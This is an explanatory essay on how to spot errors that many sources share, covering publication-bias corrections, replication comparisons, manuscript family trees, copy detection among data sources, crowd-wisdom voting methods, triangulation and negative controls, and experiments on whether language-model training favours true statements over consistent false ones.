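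The corrections can also give very different estimates. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* combines nine experiments on religion and generosity, with an uncorrected average effect of 0.21. Egger's test showed that the funnel plot was clearly lopsided. Trim-and-fill, which adds mirror images of the studies that stick out on one side, lowered the estimate to 0.09. PET gave −0.45, a sizeable effect in the opposite direction. Bartoš and colleagues warn that PET-PEESE is especially unreliable with ten or fewer studies, or when the true effect varies a lot between them.

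### The p-curve

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The p-curve is the distribution of significant p-values, those below 0.05, so missing non-significant results don't affect it. If there is no effect, these p-values are spread evenly, with 20% below 0.01 and 20% between 0.04 and 0.05. A real effect produces more p-values near zero. For the 100-person studies above, 34% of the significant p-values are below 0.01 and 13% are between 0.04 and 0.05. For studies with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the shares are 74% and 3%.

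A flat curve of significant p-values suggests that selection alone could have produced the findings. Too many p-values just below 0.05 suggest p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. The method assumes that all significant results are equally likely to be published. If researchers kept trying analyses until p fell below 0.01, the curve would look like that of a real effect.

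*On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) argues that the tests lack the properties their developers claimed. One problem is that a single p-value just under 0.05 can cancel out several very strong results. *P-curve works in practice* (Simonsohn, 2025), by one of the method's developers, replies that this can happen but rarely does. When Simonsohn added a p-value of 0.04988 to simulated sets of about ten studies, the test's chance of detecting a real effect fell by 0.1% to 5%.

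A harder question is whether p-curve can predict how often findings will replicate, meaning that a repeat study gets the same result. Replication Index's *is z curve just another p curve* (2026) reports that p-curve predicted success for 91% of the replications in a large psychology project, but only 36% succeeded. The post, which recommends a rival method, attributes the error to differences between the studies in statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Simonsohn reports simulations with widely varying power in which p-curve was off by only about 1%, and attributes larger errors to a few studies with extremely high power. These simulations can't show how p-curve performs on real papers, whose selection may not follow the simulated rules.

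### Selection models

A selection model estimates both the effect and the chance that different kinds of result get published. Suppose 1,000 laboratories run the 100-person study. Journals publish all 169 significant positive results and a fifth of the other 831, about 166. The 169 results average 0.50 and the 166 average 0.14, so the published average is 0.32. Counting each of the 166 five times brings the average back to 0.20.

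The share of published results that are significant isn't enough to show that significant results were five times as likely to be published. About half are significant, but that would also be true if the real effect were 0.39 and nothing were missing. Without selection, though, the number of estimates would change smoothly across the significance cutoff, whereas with selection there are five times as many just above it as just below. A selection model is designed to detect this step.

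Inferring missing results from published ones with a step-function selection model requires an assumption about how the results would have been distributed without selection, often a bell curve. The model also assumes that publication depends only on which range a p-value falls in. P-hacking can produce the same jump in the number of results at the significance cutoff with no studies missing, by moving results from just short of significance to just past it.

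The answer can depend on what kind of selection the analyst assumes. Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed nine experiments from 2011 that supposedly showed people sensing the future. Their method averages over many models, weighting each by how well it predicts the data. An earlier version allowed only for journals that favour significant results in either direction, and in it, models in which people could sense the future predicted the data 98 times better than models in which they couldn't. Adding models of journals that favour only positive results reduced this to 1.9 times. After PET and PEESE were also added, models with no effect predicted the data about twice as well as models with one.

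### Published effects compared with replications

Testing these corrections on real papers requires a comparison estimate that selective publication has not affected. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, used large psychology replications in which many laboratories repeated an experiment under a plan registered in advance, and the results were published regardless of the outcome. They matched 15 of these replications with meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, on the same topics. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 pairs, and the effects in the meta-analyses were on average almost three times as large as those in the replications. They then applied trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model to the meta-analyses, and concluded that none of them substantively improved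 the results.

Bartoš and colleagues tested more methods on the same 15 pairs. The ratio below is the average estimated effect divided by the average effect in the replications. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the two estimates for a topic.

| Method | Ratio to replications | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| p-curve | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.26 |
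| Three-parameter selection model | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| Averaging over 36 models | 1.16 | 0.16 |

PET-PEESE removes most of the exaggeration on average, which seems to contradict Kvarven's conclusion, but its estimates are too high on some topics and too low on others. Its typical error is only a little smaller than with no correction, and is larger than the average effect of about 0.16 that the replications found.

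P-curve may have done poorly partly because it estimates a different quantity. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) points out that p-curve estimates the average effect in the significant studies, while PET-PEESE estimates it for all studies. If true effects vary, the average in the significant studies will be higher.

Model averaging, which Bartoš and colleagues developed, did best, largely because most of its results were inconclusive. In seven of the 15 pairs, the replication found no significant effect but the uncorrected meta-analysis did. Model averaging found strong evidence for an effect in one of those seven and was inconclusive in the other six. It was also inconclusive in six of the eight pairs where the replication did find an effect.

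### Is publication bias to blame for the gap?

The corrections may have failed because they don't work well, or because something other than publication bias caused much of the gap. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, argue for the second explanation. They first note that topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications (a correlation of 0.72). The meta-analyses therefore gave some indication of which effects were larger, even though they overstated most of them.

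Lewis and colleagues then threw out every significant positive result and averaged the rest. In the example of the 1,000 laboratories, this would give 0.14, below the true effect of 0.20, so the method should overcorrect if journals select only for significance. Across the 13 topics where they could apply it, the average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17. Yet for eight of the 13, the estimate was still higher than the replication's.

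This is good evidence that selection for significance doesn't explain the whole gap, but the calculation assumes that the published non-significant results are typical of all non-significant results. If journals prefer results that narrowly miss significance, such as those with a p-value of 0.06, the published non-significant results will also be too high on average.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that the replications may have measured weaker versions of the same effects. One experiment asked people to imagine meeting a member of another social group, which in the original study was British Muslims. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites also used Muslims, although attitudes to Muslims probably differed across the nine countries involved. In the studies in the meta-analysis, researchers had chosen groups to suit their local setting.

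Another project tested whether better-designed replications would succeed. According to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications*, teams took ten findings whose original authors had objected to how an earlier project repeated them. The teams revised the methods on expert advice and ran the old and new versions side by side. The Center concludes that poor replication did not cause the earlier failures. This weakens poor replication as an explanation for those ten findings, but the project didn't test the topics in Kvarven's comparison.

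In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried a different correction on two replications with infants. They suspect that earlier corrections failed partly because each had to estimate the severity of selection from the few studies it was correcting. They instead assumed a level of severity, which can be based on evidence from many other meta-analyses.

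In one case, a meta-analysis had estimated an effect size of 0.67 for infants' preference for the way adults talk to babies, and the replication found 0.35. In the other, a meta-analysis had found that about two thirds of infants preferred a helpful character to an unhelpful one, and the replication found 49%. The correction made the forecasts better calibrated, but in the second case none of the models produced 95% prediction intervals that contained 95% of the laboratories' results. Li and colleagues suspect that unrecorded differences between the studies were the reason.

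### When the bias leaves no trace

These tests depend on small studies or on results near the significance cutoff. Suppose every laboratory tests the treatment on 1,600 people, so that every study has a standard error of 0.05. If journals publish only significant positive results, they still publish 98% of the studies, so there is hardly any bias to detect.

But suppose that journals want interestingly large effects and publish only estimates of at least 0.25. Then 16% of the studies appear, with an average effect of 0.28 instead of 0.20. Egger's regression can't detect this because all the studies are the same size. Every p-value is below one in a million, so the p-curve is overwhelming evidence of a real effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is overstated. A selection model finds no step at p = 0.05 because no results are near it. A plot of the estimates would show an abrupt cutoff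 at 0.25, but a gradual preference for larger effects wouldn't produce one.

Published results also show no sign of a design flaw that every study shares. Suppose the treatment does nothing, but the people who score the tests know who received it, and their expectations add 0.3 to the measured effect. If every study is published, the estimates will scatter symmetrically around 0.3, whatever the size of the studies. The p-curve will show many very low values, and there will be no step at the cutoff. A large replication that used the same scoring would also find 0.3, so it could not serve as an anchor.

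Data Colada, the blog that published Simonsohn's reply, makes a similar point about causes. The p-curve can help show whether a correlation will appear again, but not whether one thing causes the other. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters have more lung cancer, and repeated studies would confirm this, but lighters don't cause cancer.

### Do language models repeat the exaggeration?

A language model trained on social science papers learns from a literature that overstates many effects. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was to be expected because they selected only positive claims.

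In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems that do research will make this worse. Chauhan defines a *null result gap* as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, the gap is roughly 92% − 36%, or 56 percentage points. Chauhan estimates that automated literature search, summarising and output review would together amplify the distortion about 2.2 times (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). These multipliers are rough guesses based on related research, and Chauhan did not measure them in a working system.

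*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the findings more broadly than the originals did, even when asked to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The newest models tested date from early 2025. Overgeneralising also differs from overstating the size of an effect. A summary might leave out that a drug was tested only on young men and still report the size of its effect correctly.

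Lee proposes a more direct test but has not run it. Researchers would tell a model what was known at the start of each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, then ask how likely that trial was to succeed. Lee expects the model to be too optimistic about the trials that failed. The trials would have to finish after the model's training text was collected, because otherwise the model might remember the results.

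The outcome is hard to predict, because the same corpus also contains papers about publication bias, failed replications and the statistic that over 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. A model could use these to discount an impressive result. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that exercising self-control uses up a limited supply of it. A system that retrieved only the early papers would find consistent support for the theory, while one that also retrieved a large 2016 replication would find little.

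Training on unsuccessful results may help. Lee cites a 2025 study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions of how other reactions would turn out. A failed reaction is informative because a chemist had some reason to expect it to work.

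## Which comparisons between sources can expose an error most of them repeat?

Comparing small studies with large ones can reveal publication bias, because the bias exaggerates the results of small studies more. A mistake that spreads by copying also reaches some sources and misses others. Editors of ancient texts have used the pattern of shared mistakes since the late eighteenth century to work out how their manuscripts are related.

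### Family trees of manuscripts

Hardly any ancient works survive in the author's own handwriting, so editors work from later copies, made from earlier copies that are now lost. Every copyist could add mistakes. In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Chiesa explains how editors reconstruct who copied whom. If two manuscripts share a strange mistake, they probably inherited it from one earlier copy. Shared correct wording doesn't establish a special connection, because any careful copyist would reproduce it.

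Seneca's satire on the death of the emperor Claudius survives in three main manuscripts, now in St Gallen, London and Valenciennes. Where Seneca wrote *ac talibus* ("and such"), the London and Valenciennes manuscripts both have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. Editors conclude that both descend from a lost copy that contained this mistake. When these two manuscripts agree against St Gallen, they therefore count as only one independent source, even though they outnumber it two to one.

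All three manuscripts share another mistake, a form of *fama* ("fame") where Seneca wrote *Faba*. In the passage, a god complains that becoming a god used to be a great thing and is now a *Faba* mime, a byword for worthless entertainment. The mistake must have been in the archetype, the lost copy from which all three descend, so comparing them with each other can't reveal it. Editors recognised it because "fame" doesn't fit the sentence and they knew the Roman expression, but they would probably have missed a mistake that made sense.

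The archetype also seems to have lacked a large part of the story between chapters 7 and 8. Editors can tell that text is missing because the story jumps, but they can't recover it.

Copyists can make the same mistake independently, so a shared mistake isn't always evidence of shared ancestry. The London and Valenciennes manuscripts both have the common word *nimium* in place of the rare word *mimum*, but two copyists could easily have made that change separately. A copyist with two manuscripts could also use each to correct the other, which would remove the mistakes that show where the new copy came from. Chiesa points out that such a copy may look like the best one even though it contains no independent evidence. Someone who writes an encyclopedia article from several earlier ones can hide its ancestry in the same way.

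### Calculating the probability of copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. Suppose each question has one right answer and n wrong ones. A source working independently is wrong with probability ε and is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. A copier takes a fraction c of its answers from another source and works out the rest independently. For any one question, the probabilities are:

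| Two sources give | If they are independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| The same wrong answer | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n |
| Different answers | d | (1 − c)d |

Here d is one minus the sum of the first two probabilities. If ε is 0.2, n is 100 and c is 0.8, a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared wrong answer by about 400, and differing answers by 0.2.

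Suppose we initially put the chance that one of two bookshops copies the other at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They list the same authors for eight of ten books. Each correct list they share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each wrong list they share by 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. If all eight shared lists are right, the odds become 1.2⁸ × 0.2² / 4 = 0.043, a probability of about 4%. If seven are right and one is wrong, the odds become 1.2⁷ × 400 × 0.2² / 4 = 14.3, a probability of about 93%, even though the shops agree equally often in both cases. Some mapmakers have added fictitious streets to their maps for the same reason, since a rival's map with the same street was almost certainly copied.

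The calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, so Dong and colleagues' program alternates between two estimates, much like the EM algorithm. It estimates the right answers by voting, uses them to estimate which sources copied from which, then gives copied answers less weight and votes again.

They tested it on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about the authors. For 100 randomly chosen books, they checked the results against the names on the covers:

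| Method | Author lists right (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting shops by estimated accuracy, assuming independence | 79 |
| Discounting copies | 83 |
| Discounting copies and weighting by accuracy | 87 |
| As above, with similar lists supporting each other | 89 |

This shows that the method improves the answers. The covers contain no information about who copied whom, so they can't show whether the program identified the real copiers.

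The method is weakest against popular mistakes. If nine in ten of the sources that get a question wrong make the same mistake, independent sources will often share it, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by less than 5 instead of 400. If the program treats the mistake as correct because most sources repeat it, sharing it multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

A source that is nearly always right can also spread a mistake. Dong and colleagues simulated an attempt to establish a false answer against 25 other sources, 20 of them copiers. Even a thousand sources failed when 999 of them copied every answer from the other one. But four were enough when one was right about everything else and the other three copied only 80% of its answers. Establishing five false answers this way took more than 700 sources, because each additional shared mistake is more evidence of copying.

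### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Detecting copying takes many questions that the same sources have answered. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe a method that needs only one. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

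When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes. The capital is Harrisburg. People who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree. People who answered no expected to be in the minority, probably because they knew that Philadelphia is much more famous. Both groups therefore predicted a lot of yes votes, and the actual number was lower, so "no" was surprisingly popular.

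Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with an idealised model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In the model, people know how the vote would split if the answer were yes and how it would split if the answer were no, but they don't know which is true. They work out their confidence and predictions by the rules of probability:

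| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But the actual yes vote of 67% is below both predictions for Philadelphia and above both for Columbia.

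The experiments covered 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority answer. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions added little information.

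The art experiment involved a shared bias toward low prices. Most people know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they guess low when they see an unfamiliar one. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

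The method assumes that people answer honestly and can predict reasonably well how others will vote. At least some of them must also have evidence for the correct answer. If nobody in the crowd has heard of Harrisburg, the method can't identify it from their predictions. Prelec and colleagues note that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to rankings, and it outperformed ordinary voting rules in an online experiment with people.

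A corpus may contain something similar to these predictions, because writers who know about a popular mistake often mention it. An article that names Harrisburg as the capital might add that many people think it is Philadelphia, while an article that names Philadelphia has no reason to mention Harrisburg. A model could look for this pattern even where most articles are mistaken.

### Surprisingly popular answers from language models

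Researchers have instead tried the method on the models' own answers, with poor results. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes/no questions and had them estimate what percentage of language models would say yes. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at answering correctly. The surprisingly popular answer tended to be right on some sets of questions and wrong on others.

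On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But reversing the answers from almost any method would have improved accuracy, because the models did much worse than guessing. One model's most common answer was right on only about 9% of these questions, so the opposite answer would have been right on about 91%. To use this reversal, someone would have to know in advance which questions mislead the models. The paper's appendix reports large gains from the surprisingly popular method on this exam, but the results for individual models, between 8% and 29% correct, show none.

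*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method can do worse than a majority vote even when models make independent errors. The paper calculates the expected votes from how often the models agree on many questions, without asking for predictions. Suppose two models are always right and two toss a coin. The two good models always agree, so their votes are predictable and the method discounts them. When both coin-tossers are wrong, the vote is tied and the method chooses the wrong answer.

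Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule that favours predictable votes. They simulated four models answering two-option questions with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The original method was right 79.9% of the time, a majority vote 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%. With four real models, the inverse rule beat the majority vote on three sets of questions, but by only about 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

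Copies are predictable too. If two of four sources are copies of each other and right 70% of the time, and the other two are independent and right 80% of the time, the inverse rule picks the copies' answer whenever the pairs disagree, while the original method picks the independent sources' answer. Which rule is better depends on whether sources agree because each is accurate or because they share an origin, and the agreement alone doesn't show which. On a harder set of questions, where at least two of the four real models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7%, and the best of the new methods 24.8%.

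In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu tested the surprisingly popular method and several related methods on 871 code-review items judged by four models. All were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But they gave better estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, reducing average calibration error by 21% to 32%.

These methods can only help if some of the models have learned the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer, but that no way of combining the votes without an answer key recovers it. The 98.4% figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because if each question has four options,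 15 models picking at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

### Biases that push in opposite directions

Epidemiologists often look for studies likely to be wrong in different ways. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining several approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement between the approaches is especially convincing when their biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions.

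*Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains that a meta-analysis pools similar studies to get a more precise average. Triangulation instead looks for studies that might be expected to disagree. According to *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, the approaches can differ in their methods, study populations or measurements, and researchers should ideally choose them in advance.

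Research on influenza vaccines has two well-known biases that push in opposite directions. The vaccine looks better than it is if healthy people are more likely than frail ones to get vaccinated, and worse if doctors mainly vaccinate people who are already ill. Suppose a study with the first bias finds that the vaccine prevents 55% of hospital admissions, and a study with the second finds 40%. If there are no other errors and the vaccine works equally well in both populations, the true figure is between 40% and 55%. Ten more studies with the first bias would not raise the lower end of that range.

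This range depends on knowing the direction of each bias, which comes from how each study chose its participants. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 influenza vaccine studies and judged 19 to be at high risk of bias. In 14 of these, ill people were more likely to be vaccinated, in two, healthy people were, and three had both problems. Averaging the 19 studies therefore probably wouldn't cancel out the biases.

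A model can compare historical texts in the same way. Suppose countries A and B are at war, and the newspapers of both report that A fired first. B's papers had a motive to report this whether or not it was true, but A's papers did not. A model could give the reports in A's papers more weight if it knew who published each report and what the publishers wanted readers to believe.

### Negative controls

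A negative control is a comparison where researchers already have good reason to think the true effect is zero. If their method finds an effect anyway, something is wrong with the method. In *Spotlight influenza*, a study of elderly people in Finland, the control was hospital admissions for acute respiratory infections outside the influenza season. An influenza vaccine should not affect these, so if vaccinated people are still admitted less often, they probably differ from unvaccinated people in some other way, such as being healthier to begin with.

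*Negative controls and how to use them* distinguishes using a negative control to detect a bias from using it to correct one. Suppose vaccinated people have 0.6 times as many admissions as unvaccinated people in the influenza season and 0.8 times as many in summer. The summer figure reveals a bias. If the bias multiplies admissions by the same 0.8 in both seasons, the corrected ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the vaccine prevents 25% of admissions instead of 40%. If frailty matters more in winter, this correction will be wrong.

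A good control must be unaffected by the treatment but exposed to the same bias as the main result. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* describes a study of whether COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The study used swimmer's ear as its control. There is no evidence that the vaccines affect this condition, but the researchers expected other infections and lockdowns to influence it in the same way as myocarditis.

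A failed control is more informative than a passed one. COVID-19 vaccines are not thought to prevent infection in the first ten days after vaccination. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* explains that a method that finds a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in that period must therefore be biased. A method that finds no difference may still have a bias that appears only later.

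A fictitious street on a map is a negative control for copying, because no surveyor could have found it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues devised a similar control for language models by showing them 10,000 random 32-character strings and telling them to choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer, so shared knowledge could not make the models agree. Yet agreement between some pairs reached 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

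This measure accounts for two models both tending to choose the letter C, so these models seem to have responded to the same features of the strings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how the models work, but models trained on overlapping text could also have learned the same tendencies from it. The experiment rules out shared facts as the only reason that models agree, but it doesn't show where the shared tendencies come from.

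### Comparing parts of a corpus

A developer can divide a corpus by language, period or kind of source, then look for questions on which the parts disagree. Such a comparison, between land and ocean temperatures, exposed an error that three standard ocean records shared. In another example, from the bookshop listings, Dong and colleagues identified ten shops that more than ten others had probably copied. Most of the ten had many listings, and a model might reasonably have trusted them above the rest. But a majority vote among only these ten was right on 58% of the test books, compared with 71% for a vote among all the shops.

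A difference between parts of the corpus shows that something needs explaining, but not which side is wrong. A majority vote across the whole corpus could hide the difference. If French and English books gave different dates for a battle, and there were ten times as much English text, the vote would pick the English date.

Publication dates can also show when a claim began to spread. Suppose a king died in 1750, no text from before 1950 says he was left-handed, and hundreds of later texts do. The later texts may all depend on a single author from around 1950, who may have invented the story or found an old letter. We can use the sudden change to decide where to look, but not to decide whether the claim is true. One way to make such comparisons is with a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date.

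Agreement between two parts of a corpus is weaker evidence if one part draws on the other. Suppose English and French encyclopedias are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The English answer alone has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. If the French encyclopedia was written independently and agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But if 60% of its answers are translations from the English one, the two agree on the right answer 86.4% of the time and on the wrong one 6.4% of the time. Agreement then raises the odds to only 13.5 to 1, not much better than the 9 to 1 from the English encyclopedia alone.

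Developers could also train a separate model on each part. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest separate training to make models' errors more independent, but did not test it. But a model trained on half the text knows less, so the two models would disagree about many obscure facts even if neither half were biased.

A negative control could deal with this. The developers would also divide the corpus at random, keeping copies of the same document together, and train a model on each half. Any bias in the corpus should affect the random halves about equally, so disagreement between these two models would mostly reflect chance and missing knowledge. If the random-half models disagreed on 6% of questions and the English and French models disagreed on 10%, about 4 percentage points would need another explanation. For a fair comparison, the random halves would have to be the same size as the language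 halves.

Two models trained on separate text could still make the same mistake without inheriting it from a common source, just as the copyists independently replaced a rare Latin word with a common one. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one than others, so accurate models may be more likely to give them.

How developers divide the corpus matters more than how many parts they make. If most French and English atlases take a mountain's height from the same faulty survey, comparing the French atlases with the English ones will mostly show agreement. Grouping them by survey would expose the error if the atlases cite their surveys and at least one used a different survey.

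## Does training favour true statements over consistent false ones?

Comparing atlases by survey exposes an error only if a developer thinks to group them that way. One argument is that training should filter out some errors by itself, because scattered mistakes are harder to learn than truths.

### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Text to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so as training raises the probability of the corpus, the compressed corpus gets smaller.

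Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each answered once correctly and once wrongly. If each wrong answer is chosen at random from 16 possibilities, it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to store, so the model has to memorise 4,000 bits to learn them all. The correct answers all follow from the rules of multiplication, so a model that has learned those rules doesn't have to memorise any of them. A model with limited capacity should therefore learn the correct answers better.

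Now suppose every wrong answer is the correct one plus 1. This false rule takes hardly any more space than the true one, and a model can use it to produce all 1,000 wrong answers. So if the argument is right, training will favour the truth over scattered errors but not over a consistent false rule.

A perfectly trained model would reproduce the proportions of true and false answers in its corpus, so it would not favour the truth. Any preference for the truth must arise because the model does not fit its corpus exactly, so it could shrink with further training.

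### Krestnikov's experiments

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the prediction by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Krestnikov posted the paper in March 2026 and withdrew some of its claims in later revisions.

In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random-error version, the wrong solution has an arbitrary error at some step and might end with 2x + 11. In the consistent version, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

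Such a test can overstate a model's preference for the truth if it compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer. Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its corpus, giving 50% to the correct answer and 10% to each of five possible wrong ones. The correct answer is then five times as probable as any single wrong one. Krestnikov therefore compares the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of all the wrong answers that the corpus could have contained. On this measure, a model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer exactly 50%.

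At 86 million parameters, the correct answer held 59.0% of the probability against random errors. Compared only with the wrong answer that the corpus actually contained, it held 77.6%, which makes the preference look three times as large. Krestnikov also trained models on a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or wrongly. The table shows the correct answer's share of the probability, in percent:

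| Parameters | 3.5 million | 12 million | 26 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, each problem solved both ways | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Random errors, each problem solved once | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| One false rule, each problem solved once | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

A model that can't do the algebra will assign some probability to wrong answers, whatever its training data. A model with 3.5 million parameters assigned them 36% even after training on a corpus with no errors. The low figures for small models therefore don't mean that these models favour errors.

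In the main experiments, correct answers never had an advantage over answers that followed one consistent false rule. When the corpus contained both a correct and a false solution to each problem, the models preferred the correct one 43.5% to 48.8% of the time. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. The result was similar when Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs with false ones, and the models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

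### Predictable mistakes

A consistent false rule is both short and predictable, so these results don't show which property matters. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that the property was length, and that a model will prefer the truth more strongly when a false system takes more space to describe. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this claim.

Two experiments had seemed to support the idea that training favours true statements. In one, the corpus used up to ten false rules and chose one at random for each problem. In the other, a single false rule relied on a table of constants with 1 to 64 entries. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he compared it with all possible wrong answers. The share also fell with more false rules, from 47.8%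 for two rules to 38.7% for ten. The apparent preference had grown because the models could not predict which wrong answer would appear. Krestnikov now describes compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

The rule with a single constant is the exception to the main finding. Although this rule is consistent, the correct answer beat it at every model size, with a share of 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov built this rule differently from the others, and it is not yet known which of its properties caused the different result.

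Another experiment varied how predictable the mistakes were. To produce a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, the corpus added an offset from a fixed list of ten. A selector, such as the last digit of one of the numbers, determined which offset to use. For example, if the digit is 4 and the offset for 4 is 6, the corpus gives 34 × 7 as 244 instead of 238. A model can learn this pattern. Selectors that combine several digits are harder to learn, and the models never learned one that used every number in the problem. These are the results at 474 million parameters:

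| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Correct answer's share (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8 |
| From three digits | 48.8 |
| From two digits | 49.2 |
| From one digit | 43.4 |
| By one false rule for every problem | 49.9 |

Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. When the models could learn which mistake to expect, the correct answer's probability fell below 50%. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer indicated by the digit, by about 65 to 35. Very roughly, the correct answer had 43% of the probability, the indicated wrong answer had a little under a quarter, and the other wrong answers shared the rest.

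Krestnikov can't tell whether these models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the correct answer. The corpora being compared also contained different problems. The models saw less than half the text in their corpus, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do.

Frequency matters even more than predictability when the errors are consistent. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 53% of pairs when half the solutions in the corpus followed the false rule, in 72% when 60% did, and in 90% when 80% did. Scattered errors have much less effect. When the corpus contained four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the corpus frequencies.

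A corpus-wide bias is usually both consistent and in the majority, and nothing in these experiments suggests that training would filter it out.

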